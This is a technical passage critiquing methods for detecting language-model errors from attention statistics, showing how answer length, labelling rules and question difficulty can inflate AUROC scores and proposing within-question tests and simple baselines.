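This is 1.51 nats for 10 tokens and 3.64 for 100. The mean logarithm of self-attention, calculated earlier for such a head, is the same number with a minus sign. The head follows the same rule in both texts, and the longer text may be just as true as the shorter one. Most of the other statistics from earlier sections change too:

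| Statistic, for even attention | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean row entropy | 1.51 | 3.64 |
| Mean logarithm of self-attention (LLM-Check) | −1.51 | −3.64 |
| Mean softmax trace (HeadEntropy) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Largest Laplacian eigenvalue | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| Fiedler value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the Fiedler value is exactly 1/2 at every length. After symmetrising, the last of n tokens has a link of weight 1/(2n) to each of the others. Adding this token raises every existing nonzero eigenvalue by 1/(2n) and creates a new one equal to n × 1/(2n) = 1/2, which is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The Fiedler value does depend on length for some other attention patterns. For example, if each token attends only to the few tokens before it, the graph resembles a chain, and its Fiedler value falls as the chain gets longer.

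A long prompt weakens the effect of answer length. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean entropy over the answer's tokens is 4.66 for an answer of 10 tokens and 4.99 for one of 100, a difference of a third of a nat instead of more than two. That difference can still produce a high AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are.

Real heads don't attend evenly, so the dependence on length has to be measured. Dahlem and colleagues found that λ₂, the second eigenvalue of their attention graph, correlated with length at 0.78 in GPT-2. When they divided it by √n to remove the effect, the correlation became −0.61. A fixed formula can therefore reverse the length bias instead of removing it. Dividing by √n does this if the statistic grows more slowly than √n. For example, ln n doubles between 10 and 100 tokens, but ln n/√n falls from 0.73 to 0.46.

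### How well length alone detects errors

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared published detectors with three scores based only on length. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and gpt-4o-mini judged the answers. The first score was the number of tokens in the answer, and the other two were the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of ten answers sampled for the same question. Semantic entropy, one of the published detectors, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets.

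| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| INSIDE | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Janiak and colleagues write that length heuristics "rival or exceed" detectors such as semantic entropy. "Rival" is fair, but "exceed" overstates their results. Semantic entropy has a higher average than all three length scores for both models, and a length score beats it in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset (0.705 to 0.698, on SQuAD with Mistral-7B). The scores based on ten answers can also reflect a model's uncertainty, because its answers may vary widely in length when it is unsure. The plain token count is the fairest baseline for a detector that uses a single answer.

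Even so, a token count with an AUROC near 0.7 is competitive with many of the detectors in this literature. The score from INSIDE, which uses hidden states from several answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Mistral-7B, so much of its performance may come from length.

Janiak and colleagues did not test any attention statistic. Five of the six also wrote the LapEigvals paper, which has no length baseline. In a rough comparison across the two studies for Llama-3.1-8B, the token count reached 0.640 on TriviaQA and 0.686 on NQ-Open, while the LapEigvals probe reached 0.889 and 0.827. The studies used different temperatures, and Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, while the LapEigvals study discarded them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the probe detects more than answer length.

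Length can also predict errors because it correlates with something else that affects them, such as the type of question. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) asked six vision-language models to interpret chest X-rays. Outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402, and length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.908. But a third of the prompts were yes-or-no questions, which mostly produced short outputs and led to far fewer hallucinations than requests for a diagnosis. Length therefore probably predicted hallucinations partly because it differed between types of question.

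### When the labels depend on length too

Some of the relationship between length and error comes from the labels. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference, and counted an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3. Suppose the reference has two words and the answer contains both of them among n words. Its precision is 2/n and its recall is 1, so its score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 4/(n + 2). An 11-word answer scores 0.31 and counts as correct, but a 12-word answer containing the same two words scores 0.29 and counts as wrong.

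Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, which lengthened the answers without adding new claims. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that labelling mistakes independent of the detector's score add noise and may pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but don't favour any method. They also proved that mistakes correlated with the score bias the AUROC, and that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

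For example, a detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5 on a set of 50 right and 50 wrong answers if half of each group is long and half is short. If the labelling rule wrongly marks the 25 long right answers as errors, the labelled errors are 50 long and 25 short answers, and the 25 answers still labelled correct are all short. The detector's AUROC then rises to (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83, counting ties as half, although it is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

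Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures on four datasets and four models, using seven ways of assigning labels. Length scores did well when the labels came from word overlap or similarity between sentence embeddings, but ranked last when another language model judged the answers. The language model judges also agreed best with human raters on 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using them.

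This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Janiak and colleagues, who used a judging model and still found length competitive. In their results for Llama-3.1-8B, the plain token count also came last of the eight scores they compared, but its AUROC was still 0.67. A good judge removes the errors that a labelling rule makes because of length, but it can't remove a real tendency of wrong answers to be longer. A study that uses a judge, as the LapEigvals study did, therefore still needs a length baseline.

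### A token count against an attention score

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures, including LLM-Check's attention score. Across four benchmarks and three models, that score had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with the number of tokens. The paper suggests this is because the score adds up a contribution from every token. A sum is much more sensitive to length than an average. For the evenly attending head, the sum of the logarithms is −15 at 10 tokens and −364 at 100.

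On RAGTruth, where human annotators marked unsupported statements, token count predicted hallucinations better than any of the 46 measures for Llama-2-13B, with an AUROC of 0.75. The attention score came next with 0.69. Hallucinations occurred in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. A longer answer has more places for an unsupported statement, as with the summaries that HalluZig classified.

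Agnimo and colleagues then compared only answers from the same fifth by length. The token count's average performance fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, as it should when the answers have similar lengths. For Llama-2-13B, the attention score's performance ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the fifths, improving as answers got longer. The longest fifth contains only about 60 supported answers, but 0.77 is too far above 0.5 to be chance. So the attention score contains some information beyond length in that model, at least for long answers. Mistral-7B did not show the same trend.

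### Length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this comparison:

1. Sort the answers by their number of tokens, leaving out the prompt, and divide them into groups of equal size. Use the smallest number of groups for which each has at least 25 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and the rank correlation between score and length within each group is below 0.10 in size.
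2. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and subtract the prediction from each score.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the remaining differences in each group.
4. Average these AUROCs, weighting each by the group's number of wrong–right pairs.

Suppose one group has 20 wrong and 20 right answers, which makes 400 pairs, and its AUROC is 0.60. Another group has 30 of each, which makes 900 pairs, and its AUROC is 0.70. The length-controlled AUROC is (400 × 0.60 + 900 × 0.70)/1,300, or 0.67.

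Counting pairs gives little weight to lopsided groups. A group with 39 wrong answers and one right answer has only 39 pairs, although it has as many answers as the group with 400 pairs. This weighting is sensible because such a group provides almost no evidence about whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

The method can remove too little or too much of the length effect. Step 2 removes only a linear effect, so a curved relationship between length and the score can remain within a group. If a model makes a mistake and then writes more to justify it, length is partly a consequence of the error, and controlling for length removes some useful signal. Length-controlled AUROC therefore measures what a statistic adds to a token count, which is usually what someone choosing a detector needs to know.

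### What remains after the control

Dahlem and colleagues first tested length alone as a detector, using 300 answers from each of three benchmarks. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. The HaluEval figure is higher than nearly every published result for an attention-based detector, so a score on these HaluEval answers that doesn't control for length is almost no evidence that a statistic measures more than length.

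The control lowered the AUROC of some measures by as much as 0.28. Dahlem and colleagues report that their capacity measures, which are based on conductance and the second singular value σ₂, still had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84. (A σ₂ close to 1 indicates a bottleneck.) That range covers only the better results. They tested three capacity measures on 15 combinations of model and dataset, and only 15 of the 45 results reached 0.62. Eleven of those were on HaluEval, four on MedHallu and none on TruthfulQA.

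The table compares one of these measures, the standard deviation of σ₂ over all heads and layers, with LLM-Check's attention score. Each cell gives the length-controlled AUROC of the σ₂ measure followed by that of the attention score:

| Model | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
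| BERT | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Both average 0.62. This is a little surprising because self-attention depends directly on length, but a statistic can depend heavily on length and also measure something else.

These are small or old models, so Dahlem and colleagues repeated the HaluEval test on five newer ones with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The σ₂ measure and a conductance measure scored between 0.66 and 0.79. Results were again weaker on TruthfulQA and MedHallu. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe combining the three capacity measures reached 0.72 on HaluEval, 0.61 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on MedHallu.

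The asymmetry coefficient G, which in a causal model reflects how much tokens attend to other tokens rather than to themselves, mostly scored between 0.53 and 0.63. It scored much higher on HaluEval for the Flan-T5 decoder (0.78) and Pythia-160M (0.82). Dahlem and colleagues offer hypotheses for this based on the two models' designs. The high score for Pythia-160M did not recur in the newer models. Adding G to a probe on the capacity measures raised the probe's score by only 0.012 on average.

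### Little overlap, supplied answers and a free choice of sign

The best length-controlled scores come from HaluEval, but the control works least well there. When Dahlem and colleagues divided its answers into quarters by length, the share of wrong answers ranged from a few percent in one quarter to about 99% in another. Nearly all the useful pairs therefore come from answers of middling length. Even among those answers, the share of wrong ones may rise steeply from one token to the next, so a small remaining effect of length could still raise the AUROC. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that HaluEval is the most confounded of the three benchmarks. A score of 0.84 on it is weaker evidence than the same score on a benchmark where right and wrong answers have similar lengths.

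Forced scoring makes this problem worse. The wrong answers in HaluEval came with the benchmark, so their length reflects how the dataset was built, not how the tested model makes mistakes. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, where models wrote their own answers, the token count reached only about 0.7. A detector tested on HaluEval's supplied answers may therefore be tested with a length difference that never occurs in use.

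The objection applies only when a model is run over an answer it didn't write. In a causal model, a token's attention doesn't depend on later tokens, so a second pass over the model's own answer recovers the same weights, apart from rounding. Agnimo and colleagues did this for RAGTruth, running each of their three models over its own answers.

The free choice of sign, described earlier, also inflates the results. Because Dahlem and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, a useless statistic scores slightly above 0.5 on average. With the 618 MedHallu answers in their test set, the standard error is about 0.023, so that average would be about 0.52. For the same reason, their confidence intervals can't extend below 0.50. Results of 0.53 or 0.55 on MedHallu are therefore no evidence of a signal, although the choice of sign can't explain 0.84 on the much larger HaluEval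 set.

### Does the direction really reverse?

Choosing the sign afterwards matters more for the study's main empirical claim. Dahlem and colleagues say that, after controlling for length, wrong answers still tend towards low conductance on HaluEval and high conductance on MedHallu.

Length is a simpler explanation than two opposite kinds of routing failure. The correlation between length and error was +0.70 on HaluEval and −0.21 on MedHallu. Any statistic that steadily rises or falls with length would reverse direction between these two datasets. It would also show a much larger difference on HaluEval, which matches the results for Pythia-160M.

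The length-controlled results can't settle this, because flipping every AUROC below 0.5 discards the direction. The evidence for the reversal is Cohen's d and the share of errors in each third of the conductance values, and Dahlem and colleagues don't describe adjusting either for length. They also report that the direction was consistent across length groups in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The reversal could still be real, but the study doesn't establish it. Publishing the unflipped length-controlled AUROCs would be a simple test.

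The correlation for MedHallu is also uncertain. Its p-value of 0.037 implies a sample of only about 100 answers. A correlation of −0.21 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 if the groups are normally distributed and equal in size, but length reached 0.74 on MedHallu. Either the two figures come from quite different samples or the relationship between length and error is not linear.

### Two readings of TruthfulQA

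Length and attention statistics both barely predict error on TruthfulQA. Some detailed results are slightly above the 0.50 to 0.57 range given earlier, reaching 0.61 for the capacity measures and 0.63 for LLM-Check's hidden-state score. Dahlem and colleagues suggest that either missing knowledge involves no routing fault or the answers are too short for the statistics to work.

The results could also mean that the measures mostly detect length and fail when length stops being informative. Scores are higher on HaluEval, where the answers are even shorter, which suggests that short answers are not the whole problem. Dahlem and colleagues say that a proper test needs a dataset of long answers with known gaps in knowledge and no correlation between length and error. Such a dataset would help to test all three explanations.

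### Which tokens receive attention, and from whom

Even after controlling for length, a complicated graph statistic may measure nothing that a simple one would miss. Dahlem and colleagues tested this by comparing each attention matrix with randomized versions that keep its degrees, so that every token receives as much attention as before but from different tokens. They expressed the real value of a statistic as how many standard deviations it lies above or below the randomized average. If the real conductance is 0.30 and the randomized matrices average 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the result is −2.

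With this adjustment, the AUROC of conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, while that of σ₂ stayed between 0.72 and 0.80. So conductance mostly reflects which tokens receive a lot of attention, which a detector can find by adding up the columns of the attention matrix, as SinkProbe does. σ₂ also contains information about which tokens attend to which. For example, suppose every token attends only to itself, or evenly to all tokens, earlier and later. In both cases each token receives exactly one unit of attention, so the degrees are the same, but σ₂ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

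This is some of the better evidence that the connections in an attention graph matter, but it doesn't replace length control. The randomized matrices have as many tokens as the real one, which should remove some of the effect of length but evidently doesn't remove all of it. In a related test, Dahlem and colleagues used randomized matrices that matched the entropy of the real ones. For Pythia-160M on HaluEval, conductance still had an AUROC of 0.94 after that adjustment, compared with 0.62 to 0.82 for the two conductance measures under length control. Some effect of length may remain because randomized values vary less for longer texts, so the same gap between real and randomized values amounts to more standard deviations.

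*Detecting Language Model Errors from the Graph and Spectral Statistics of Attention* argues that length isn't responsible for the difference between conductance and σ₂, because a statistical test found no significant variation across length quarters. This is weak support, since the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. Calculating the length-controlled AUROC of the adjusted scores would be more convincing.

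### Accuracy by proof length

Noël also considered length in *Geometry of Reason*, the study of valid and invalid proofs. One of its tables groups the proofs by length and gives the spectral classifier's accuracy in each group. This is a good start, but the table leaves out the share of valid proofs in each group and the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length.

Without these figures, high accuracy in every group doesn't rule out length as the explanation. If 90% of the short proofs are valid and 90% of the long ones are invalid, a classifier that calls every short proof valid and every long proof invalid is right 90% of the time in both groups, even though it can't distinguish between two proofs of the same length. A spectral measure that follows length closely would achieve the same accuracy.

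This is a realistic worry, because the people and the language models that wrote these proofs may well differ in how much they write, and Bao and colleagues found that the spectral measures change with length even when there are no errors. The check would take little work because Noël already has the token count of each of the 454 proofs. He could choose a length threshold the same way he chose the spectral one and report both accuracies, along with the AUROC of the spectral measure within each length group.

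## Checking whether the statistic only measures the difficulty of the prompt

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 hard questions, 30 of them correctly. A statistic takes one value for every easy question and a higher value for every hard one, whatever the model answers. Pairing each of the 80 wrong answers with each of the 120 right ones gives 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 of them, the wrong answer is to a hard question and the right one to an easy question, so the wrong answer scores higher. It scores lower in 300 pairs, and the remaining 3,000 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500)/9,600, or 0.81.

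Many of the detectors described so far score lower than that. Yet this statistic doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question, and its AUROC would be 0.5 on a set of only hard questions. Controlling for answer length wouldn't reveal this, because all 200 answers could be equally long.

### Why attention statistics are exposed

Under the causal mask, each row of an attention matrix depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the prompt's rows are fixed before the answer begins. With 400 prompt tokens and 10 answer tokens, 400 of the 410 rows are the same whichever answer the model samples. These rows carry no information about the answer itself, so they can help predict an error only by reflecting the kind of question the model received.

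Averaging over all rows can hide the part that depends on the answer. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and the answer has 10, and attention entropy over the answer's tokens is 1 nat higher for wrong answers than for right ones to the same question, which would be a large effect. The average over all 410 rows rises by only 10/410, or 0.024 nats, and two prompts can easily differ by more than that. LLM-Check's attention score averages over the prompt and answer in this way. In SinkProbe, the first token's sink score averages 410 weights, of which 10 come from the answer. In a graph of the whole text, 95% of the possible links between tokens join two prompt tokens.

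The prompt's share of the rows falls as the answer gets longer. If a reasoning model writes 4,000 tokens after the same prompt, the prompt supplies only 9% of the rows. Using only the answer's rows would remove the part fixed by the prompt, but difficulty would still influence the statistic, because the answer's tokens attend to the prompt and their queries depend on it.

In HeadEntropy, probes on the question's tokens alone achieved well over half of the full method's margin above chance, so much of the method's signal may reflect the difficulty of the prompt.

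### Comparing answers to the same question

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which both answer the same question. The first term covers those pairs and the second covers the rest. A score that depends only on the question is the same for both answers in a same-question pair, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. The usual design has one answer per question, so λ is 0 and the AUROC never compares two answers to the same question.

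Sampling several answers per question and pooling them hardly helps. Suppose the 200 answers in the opening example were ten answers to each of ten easy and ten hard questions, with nine right answers to each easy question and three to each hard one. Only 300 of the 9,600 pairs would then come from the same question, so λ would be 0.03. A statistic that ranked the answers perfectly within every question, but varied at random from one question to the next, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.52, so the within-question AUROC has to be calculated separately.

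To test how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut scored 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each answer's score was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, calculated without looking at the answer or the question. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 difficult science questions with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.917. This score needs correctness labels for the other attempts, so it isn't a practical detector, but the results show that an AUROC near 0.9 can come entirely from differences between questions.

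Bulut then reconstructed a published result in which a probe on hidden states used the first four tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. He used a public collection of 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem AUROC stayed at chance at all ten positions he tested, up to token 512. By token 16, even the pooled AUROC was indistinguishable from chance, so the probe had probably picked up traces of the prompt that faded as the model wrote.

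A probe trained on pooled answers might miss a weak within-problem signal because differences between problems dominate its training. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and retrained the probe. The within-problem AUROC rose to at most 0.556. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems, and in two of those the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

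These results concern hidden states early in an answer, while most attention detectors use the whole answer, which should contain more evidence of a mistake. But a statistic that includes the prompt's rows is always partly determined by the prompt, although less so when the answer is long.

### Adding question features to the baseline

With only one answer per question, a researcher can still check how much a detector adds to a baseline that uses only the question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The model solved logic puzzles, and a probe used its hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model stated an answer.

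On a set of 1,164 puzzles, adding the hidden states to the model's token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the number of proof steps, the increase was only 0.053, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin rightly does not treat the difference as the share of the signal due to difficulty, because the two sources of information overlap. The second baseline is also stronger than any available in practice, since one of the six facts is which option is correct.

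Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which removes differences in difficulty but not in length or pace. Among 73 pairs set aside for testing, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74%, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. However, a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the conclusion usually came sooner in the wrong answer. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where this happened and 52% of the rest, so much of its success may have come from detecting answers that were about to finish early. On school mathematics problems, the probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs, which is compatible with chance.

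A baseline built from the question's text can also miss much of the prompt's difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested probes that predicted correctness from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The probes were compared with baselines that used the question's wording, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, on a new set of 784 factual questions, the probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, which was within the noise. For Llama-3.2-3B, on samples of two existing question sets, it was 21 to 25 points more accurate.

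The probe in the Llama result only measures difficulty, because it uses a hidden state from before the answer. That state is the same for every answer the model might sample, so the probe's within-question AUROC has to be 0.5. The 21 to 25 points must reflect how difficult the question is for this particular model, in ways that the baselines don't capture. A baseline that uses the model's own attention to the prompt is therefore a more demanding test than one that uses the question's text.

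### Clues in the answer and in the benchmark

Some errors can be detected from the text alone. In one experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), small models wrote the conclusions of logical arguments. Ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe on the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model (AUROC 0.947 compared with 0.818). The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a reader could see at a glance. Four measures of the question's difficulty also predicted correctness better than every probe that used only hidden states from before the answer.

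The labels also mattered. When Villuri and colleagues labelled the answers by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, but only 5.5% did when two models were used to judge them by a strict standard. With the keyword labels, the probe reached 0.856 and the ten features 0.870. Keyword matches depend partly on how an answer is written, so a probe can predict these labels from style alone.

They then removed the clues in the answer's form by asking a model to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a given conclusion followed from the premises. Each false conclusion differed from a true one by a single change in meaning. A probe on the hidden states of a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.96, although the model answered "yes" every time. A probe still reached 0.82 after the premises were deleted, which means much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.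 For false conclusions that only swapped two roles, deleting the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592.

The same deletion would be easy to test on attention detectors. If a detector of invalid proofs still works without the theorem's statement, it can't be checking whether the proof establishes the theorem, though it might detect a bad step inside the proof.

Benchmarks with ready-made answers can make such clues unusually strong. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and reported that a text-only baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. That figure is hard to interpret because the published formula measures the similarity between the wrong answer and the reference, which gives one number per pair of answers and can't by itself be used to identify the wrong one. If the baseline instead compared each answer with the reference,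 right answers would automatically score higher. It is still plausible that text clues are strong on HaluEval, since length alone reached 0.96 on it in the study by Dahlem and colleagues.

In a second, more informative experiment, a probe on changes in the hidden states between layers had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Some of the drop could come from the change of labels or from subtler errors in the model's own answers, but a score on the supplied answers is still a poor guide to how well the probe would perform in use.

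Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report scores from 0.39 to 0.78 in their table for RAGTruth, where models wrote the answers, although they claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The highest score came from a method that compares the hidden states of ten sampled answers, so they overstate the case when they describe RAGTruth as unsolved by all 22 methods. None of the 22 methods is an attention statistic, and the other studies above also tested hidden states or output probabilities. Attention detectors can use the same controls directly, but they may give different results.

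### Tests of attention within one question

Two experiments do concern attention. In one, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with copies in which only the number had changed. This comparison made the attention score much better at detecting wrong numbers, and neither difficulty nor length can explain much of that improvement.

In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël had Llama-3.1-8B generate 16 proofs for each theorem and used HFER, an attention-based measure, to select one. The selected proof was correct for 34.2% of theorems, compared with 22.4% for a random choice and 29.8% for the proof the model gave the highest probability. All 16 candidates were attempts at the same theorem, so its difficulty can't explain the improvement over random choice.

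The benchmark has 488 theorems, so each percentage has a standard error of at least two points. The lead over random choice is convincing, but the 4.4-point lead over the model's probabilities is less certain. HFER depends on the hidden states and the length of the text as well as the attention graph. Always choosing the shortest proof might work just as well, but the comparison included no such baseline. It would also help to know how many theorems had at least one correct proof among the 16, because no selection method could do better than that.

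This comparison shows why the two kinds of AUROC should be separated. The model's probabilities had a higher AUROC than HFER (0.979 compared with 0.962) but selected fewer correct proofs. Noël says this is because probabilities miss errors the model makes confidently. A simpler possibility is that the AUROC compares proofs of different theorems, so a measure can score well by recognising easy theorems, which doesn't help it choose between proofs of the same theorem. The 16 proofs per theorem already exist, so calculating the within-theorem AUROC for both measures would take little work.

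### Proof size and difficulty

*Geometry of Reason* also has a table that groups the main set of 454 proofs by the number of tactics, which are the individual commands in a Lean proof. The last column converts each effect to an AUROC, assuming bell curves of equal width:

| Tactics in the proof | Proofs | Cohen's d | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 6.69 | over 0.99 |
| 2–3 | 69 | 3.29 | 0.99 |
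| 4–6 | 72 | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 7 or more | 206 | 1.31 | 0.82 |

The effect falls by four-fifths as the proofs get longer. Even the smallest effect is conventionally large, which Noël presents as evidence that the signal holds at every level of difficulty. Weighted by the number of proofs, the four effects average 3.00, the same as the headline result for this model. Without the one-tactic proofs, the average is 1.87. By this rough calculation (effect sizes don't combine exactly like this), the one-tactic proofs contribute about half of the headline effect, though they make up less than a quarter of the proofs and contain the least reasoning. A gap of more than six standard deviations between single commands seems more likely to reflect how people and models write Lean than how well they reason.

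Grouping by number of tactics also doesn't control for difficulty, because that number is a property of the proof, not the theorem. A model's failed one-line attempt at an olympiad problem is in the same group as a person's one-line solution to a trivial exercise. The valid and invalid proofs in that group could differ in difficulty even more than those in the full set. The table doesn't give the number of valid proofs in each group, and authorship remains a confound in every group.

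Another table groups the proofs by the source of the problem, which is closer to a measure of difficulty. Accuracy was 100% for olympiad problems and 93.5% for problems from easier competitions, and Noël concludes from this that the signal is stronger for complex reasoning. The tactic table shows the opposite trend. The olympiad group contains only 12 proofs, and its confidence interval extends down to 73.5%, so it provides almost no evidence about difficulty.

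### Spectral shifts without errors

Hard and easy questions differ in wording, topic and sometimes language. These differences can change an attention graph even when the text contains no mistake. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) compared active sentences with their passive versions, such as "The man wrote the book" and "The book was written by the man", in twelve models. It used 200 pairs matched for token length in each of ten languages.

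In Phi-3-mini, changing an English sentence from active to passive lowered the Fiedler value at layer 2 from about 0.90 to 0.14. The value was 0.08 at layer 3 and had recovered by layer 6. In the other nine languages, it changed by less than 0.06. English questions raised it slightly. A detector that treated a low Fiedler value at layer 2 as a sign of error would flag passive English sentences in this model, whether or not they were true.

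The effect is much smaller in Llama models, where passive sentences lowered the Fiedler value by about 0.01 on average over layers 2 to 5. But errors can also have a small effect. When Noël deliberately damaged valid proofs in the other study, the value in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.455 to 0.433 at layer 6 and from 0.547 to 0.530 at the last layer. The comparison is loose because the texts and layers differ, but changing the grammar shifted the value by an amount of the same order of magnitude as damaging the logic.

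The language of a prompt can affect the statistic more than its grammar does. Qwen2.5-7B had an average Fiedler value of about 0.12 for English and 0.70 for other languages. On a set of questions in several languages, a detector based on this value would mostly separate English from the rest. If the model also made more mistakes in some languages, the detector would appear to detect mistakes.

Noël attributes the collapse in Phi-3 to a shift in training from code to conversation, because he found the collapse in Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 but not in Phi-1.5, Phi-2 or Phi-4. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but these models differ in many other ways, and he didn't train two versions that differed only in that training. Whatever the cause, the normal range of a spectral measure depends on the model, the language and the type of sentence, so a low value can be a sign of error only when those are held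 fixed.

### A test that holds the question fixed

A better test of an attention detector would compare several answers to each question:

1. Choose questions that the model sometimes gets right, and sample 10 to 20 answers to each.
2. Label the answers by a rule that doesn't depend on their length or format, and mark those that the token limit cut off.
3. If the detector needs training, keep all the answers to a question together, so that none of the test questions appear in the training data.
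4. Calculate the AUROC for each question that has both right and wrong answers, and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling questions, since answers to the same question aren't independent.

The average over questions depends on how they are weighted. Weighting by wrong–right pairs gives more influence to questions on which the model is evenly divided, because ten answers make 25 pairs if five are right but only 9 if nine are right. Bulut tried two weightings, which gave 0.496 and 0.515 for the same probe.

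Three baselines would show where the detector's performance comes from. The first applies the same statistic to the prompt's rows alone. If it matches the full detector when all questions are pooled, the answer adds little. Answers to the same question share a prompt, so this baseline's AUROC within a question must be exactly 0.5, and any other value means there is a mistake in the code. The second baseline uses the question's text, including its length, subject and wording. The third uses surface features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. It is the most important baseline within a question because it can detect differences like the early finishes that Kirin found. Comparing only answers of similar length would also help check for this.

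If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, as it might with a common misconception, there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, so the within-question AUROC doesn't measure how well the statistic detects such errors. Strong models also produce few usable questions. Of the 2,000 school mathematics problems that Kirin tried, only 93 produced both right and wrong answers. Raising the temperature would produce more, but many of the extra errors would be slips caused by random sampling.

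### When predicting difficulty is useful

For some purposes, recognising a hard question is enough. In the opening example, a system that passed the hard questions to a person or a stronger model would answer the rest with 90% accuracy, compared with 60% on all questions. It could also use the statistic to decide how much computation to spend on each question. But it couldn't use the statistic to find the false sentence in a long answer, or to choose the best of several answers to one question, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them. Bulut nevertheless describes choosing among answers, along with routing questions by difficulty, as a use of the difficulty signal.

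A detector meant for routing has to beat a different baseline, a simple classifier of the question's text. It should use only the prompt, so that the system doesn't generate an answer it may throw away. Its accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. The statistic in the opening example would be valuable to a general assistant that receives both easy and hard questions, but worthless to a service that receives only hard ones.

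## Comparing with cheaper signals and moving to a new model

An attention detector is only worth using if it finds errors that simpler signals miss. A language model already computes a probability for every token it writes, so averaging the logarithms of those probabilities takes almost no extra compute. A probe on the hidden states needs labelled answers, but its input can be a single vector per token. Repeated sampling, which checks whether several answers to the same question agree, needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

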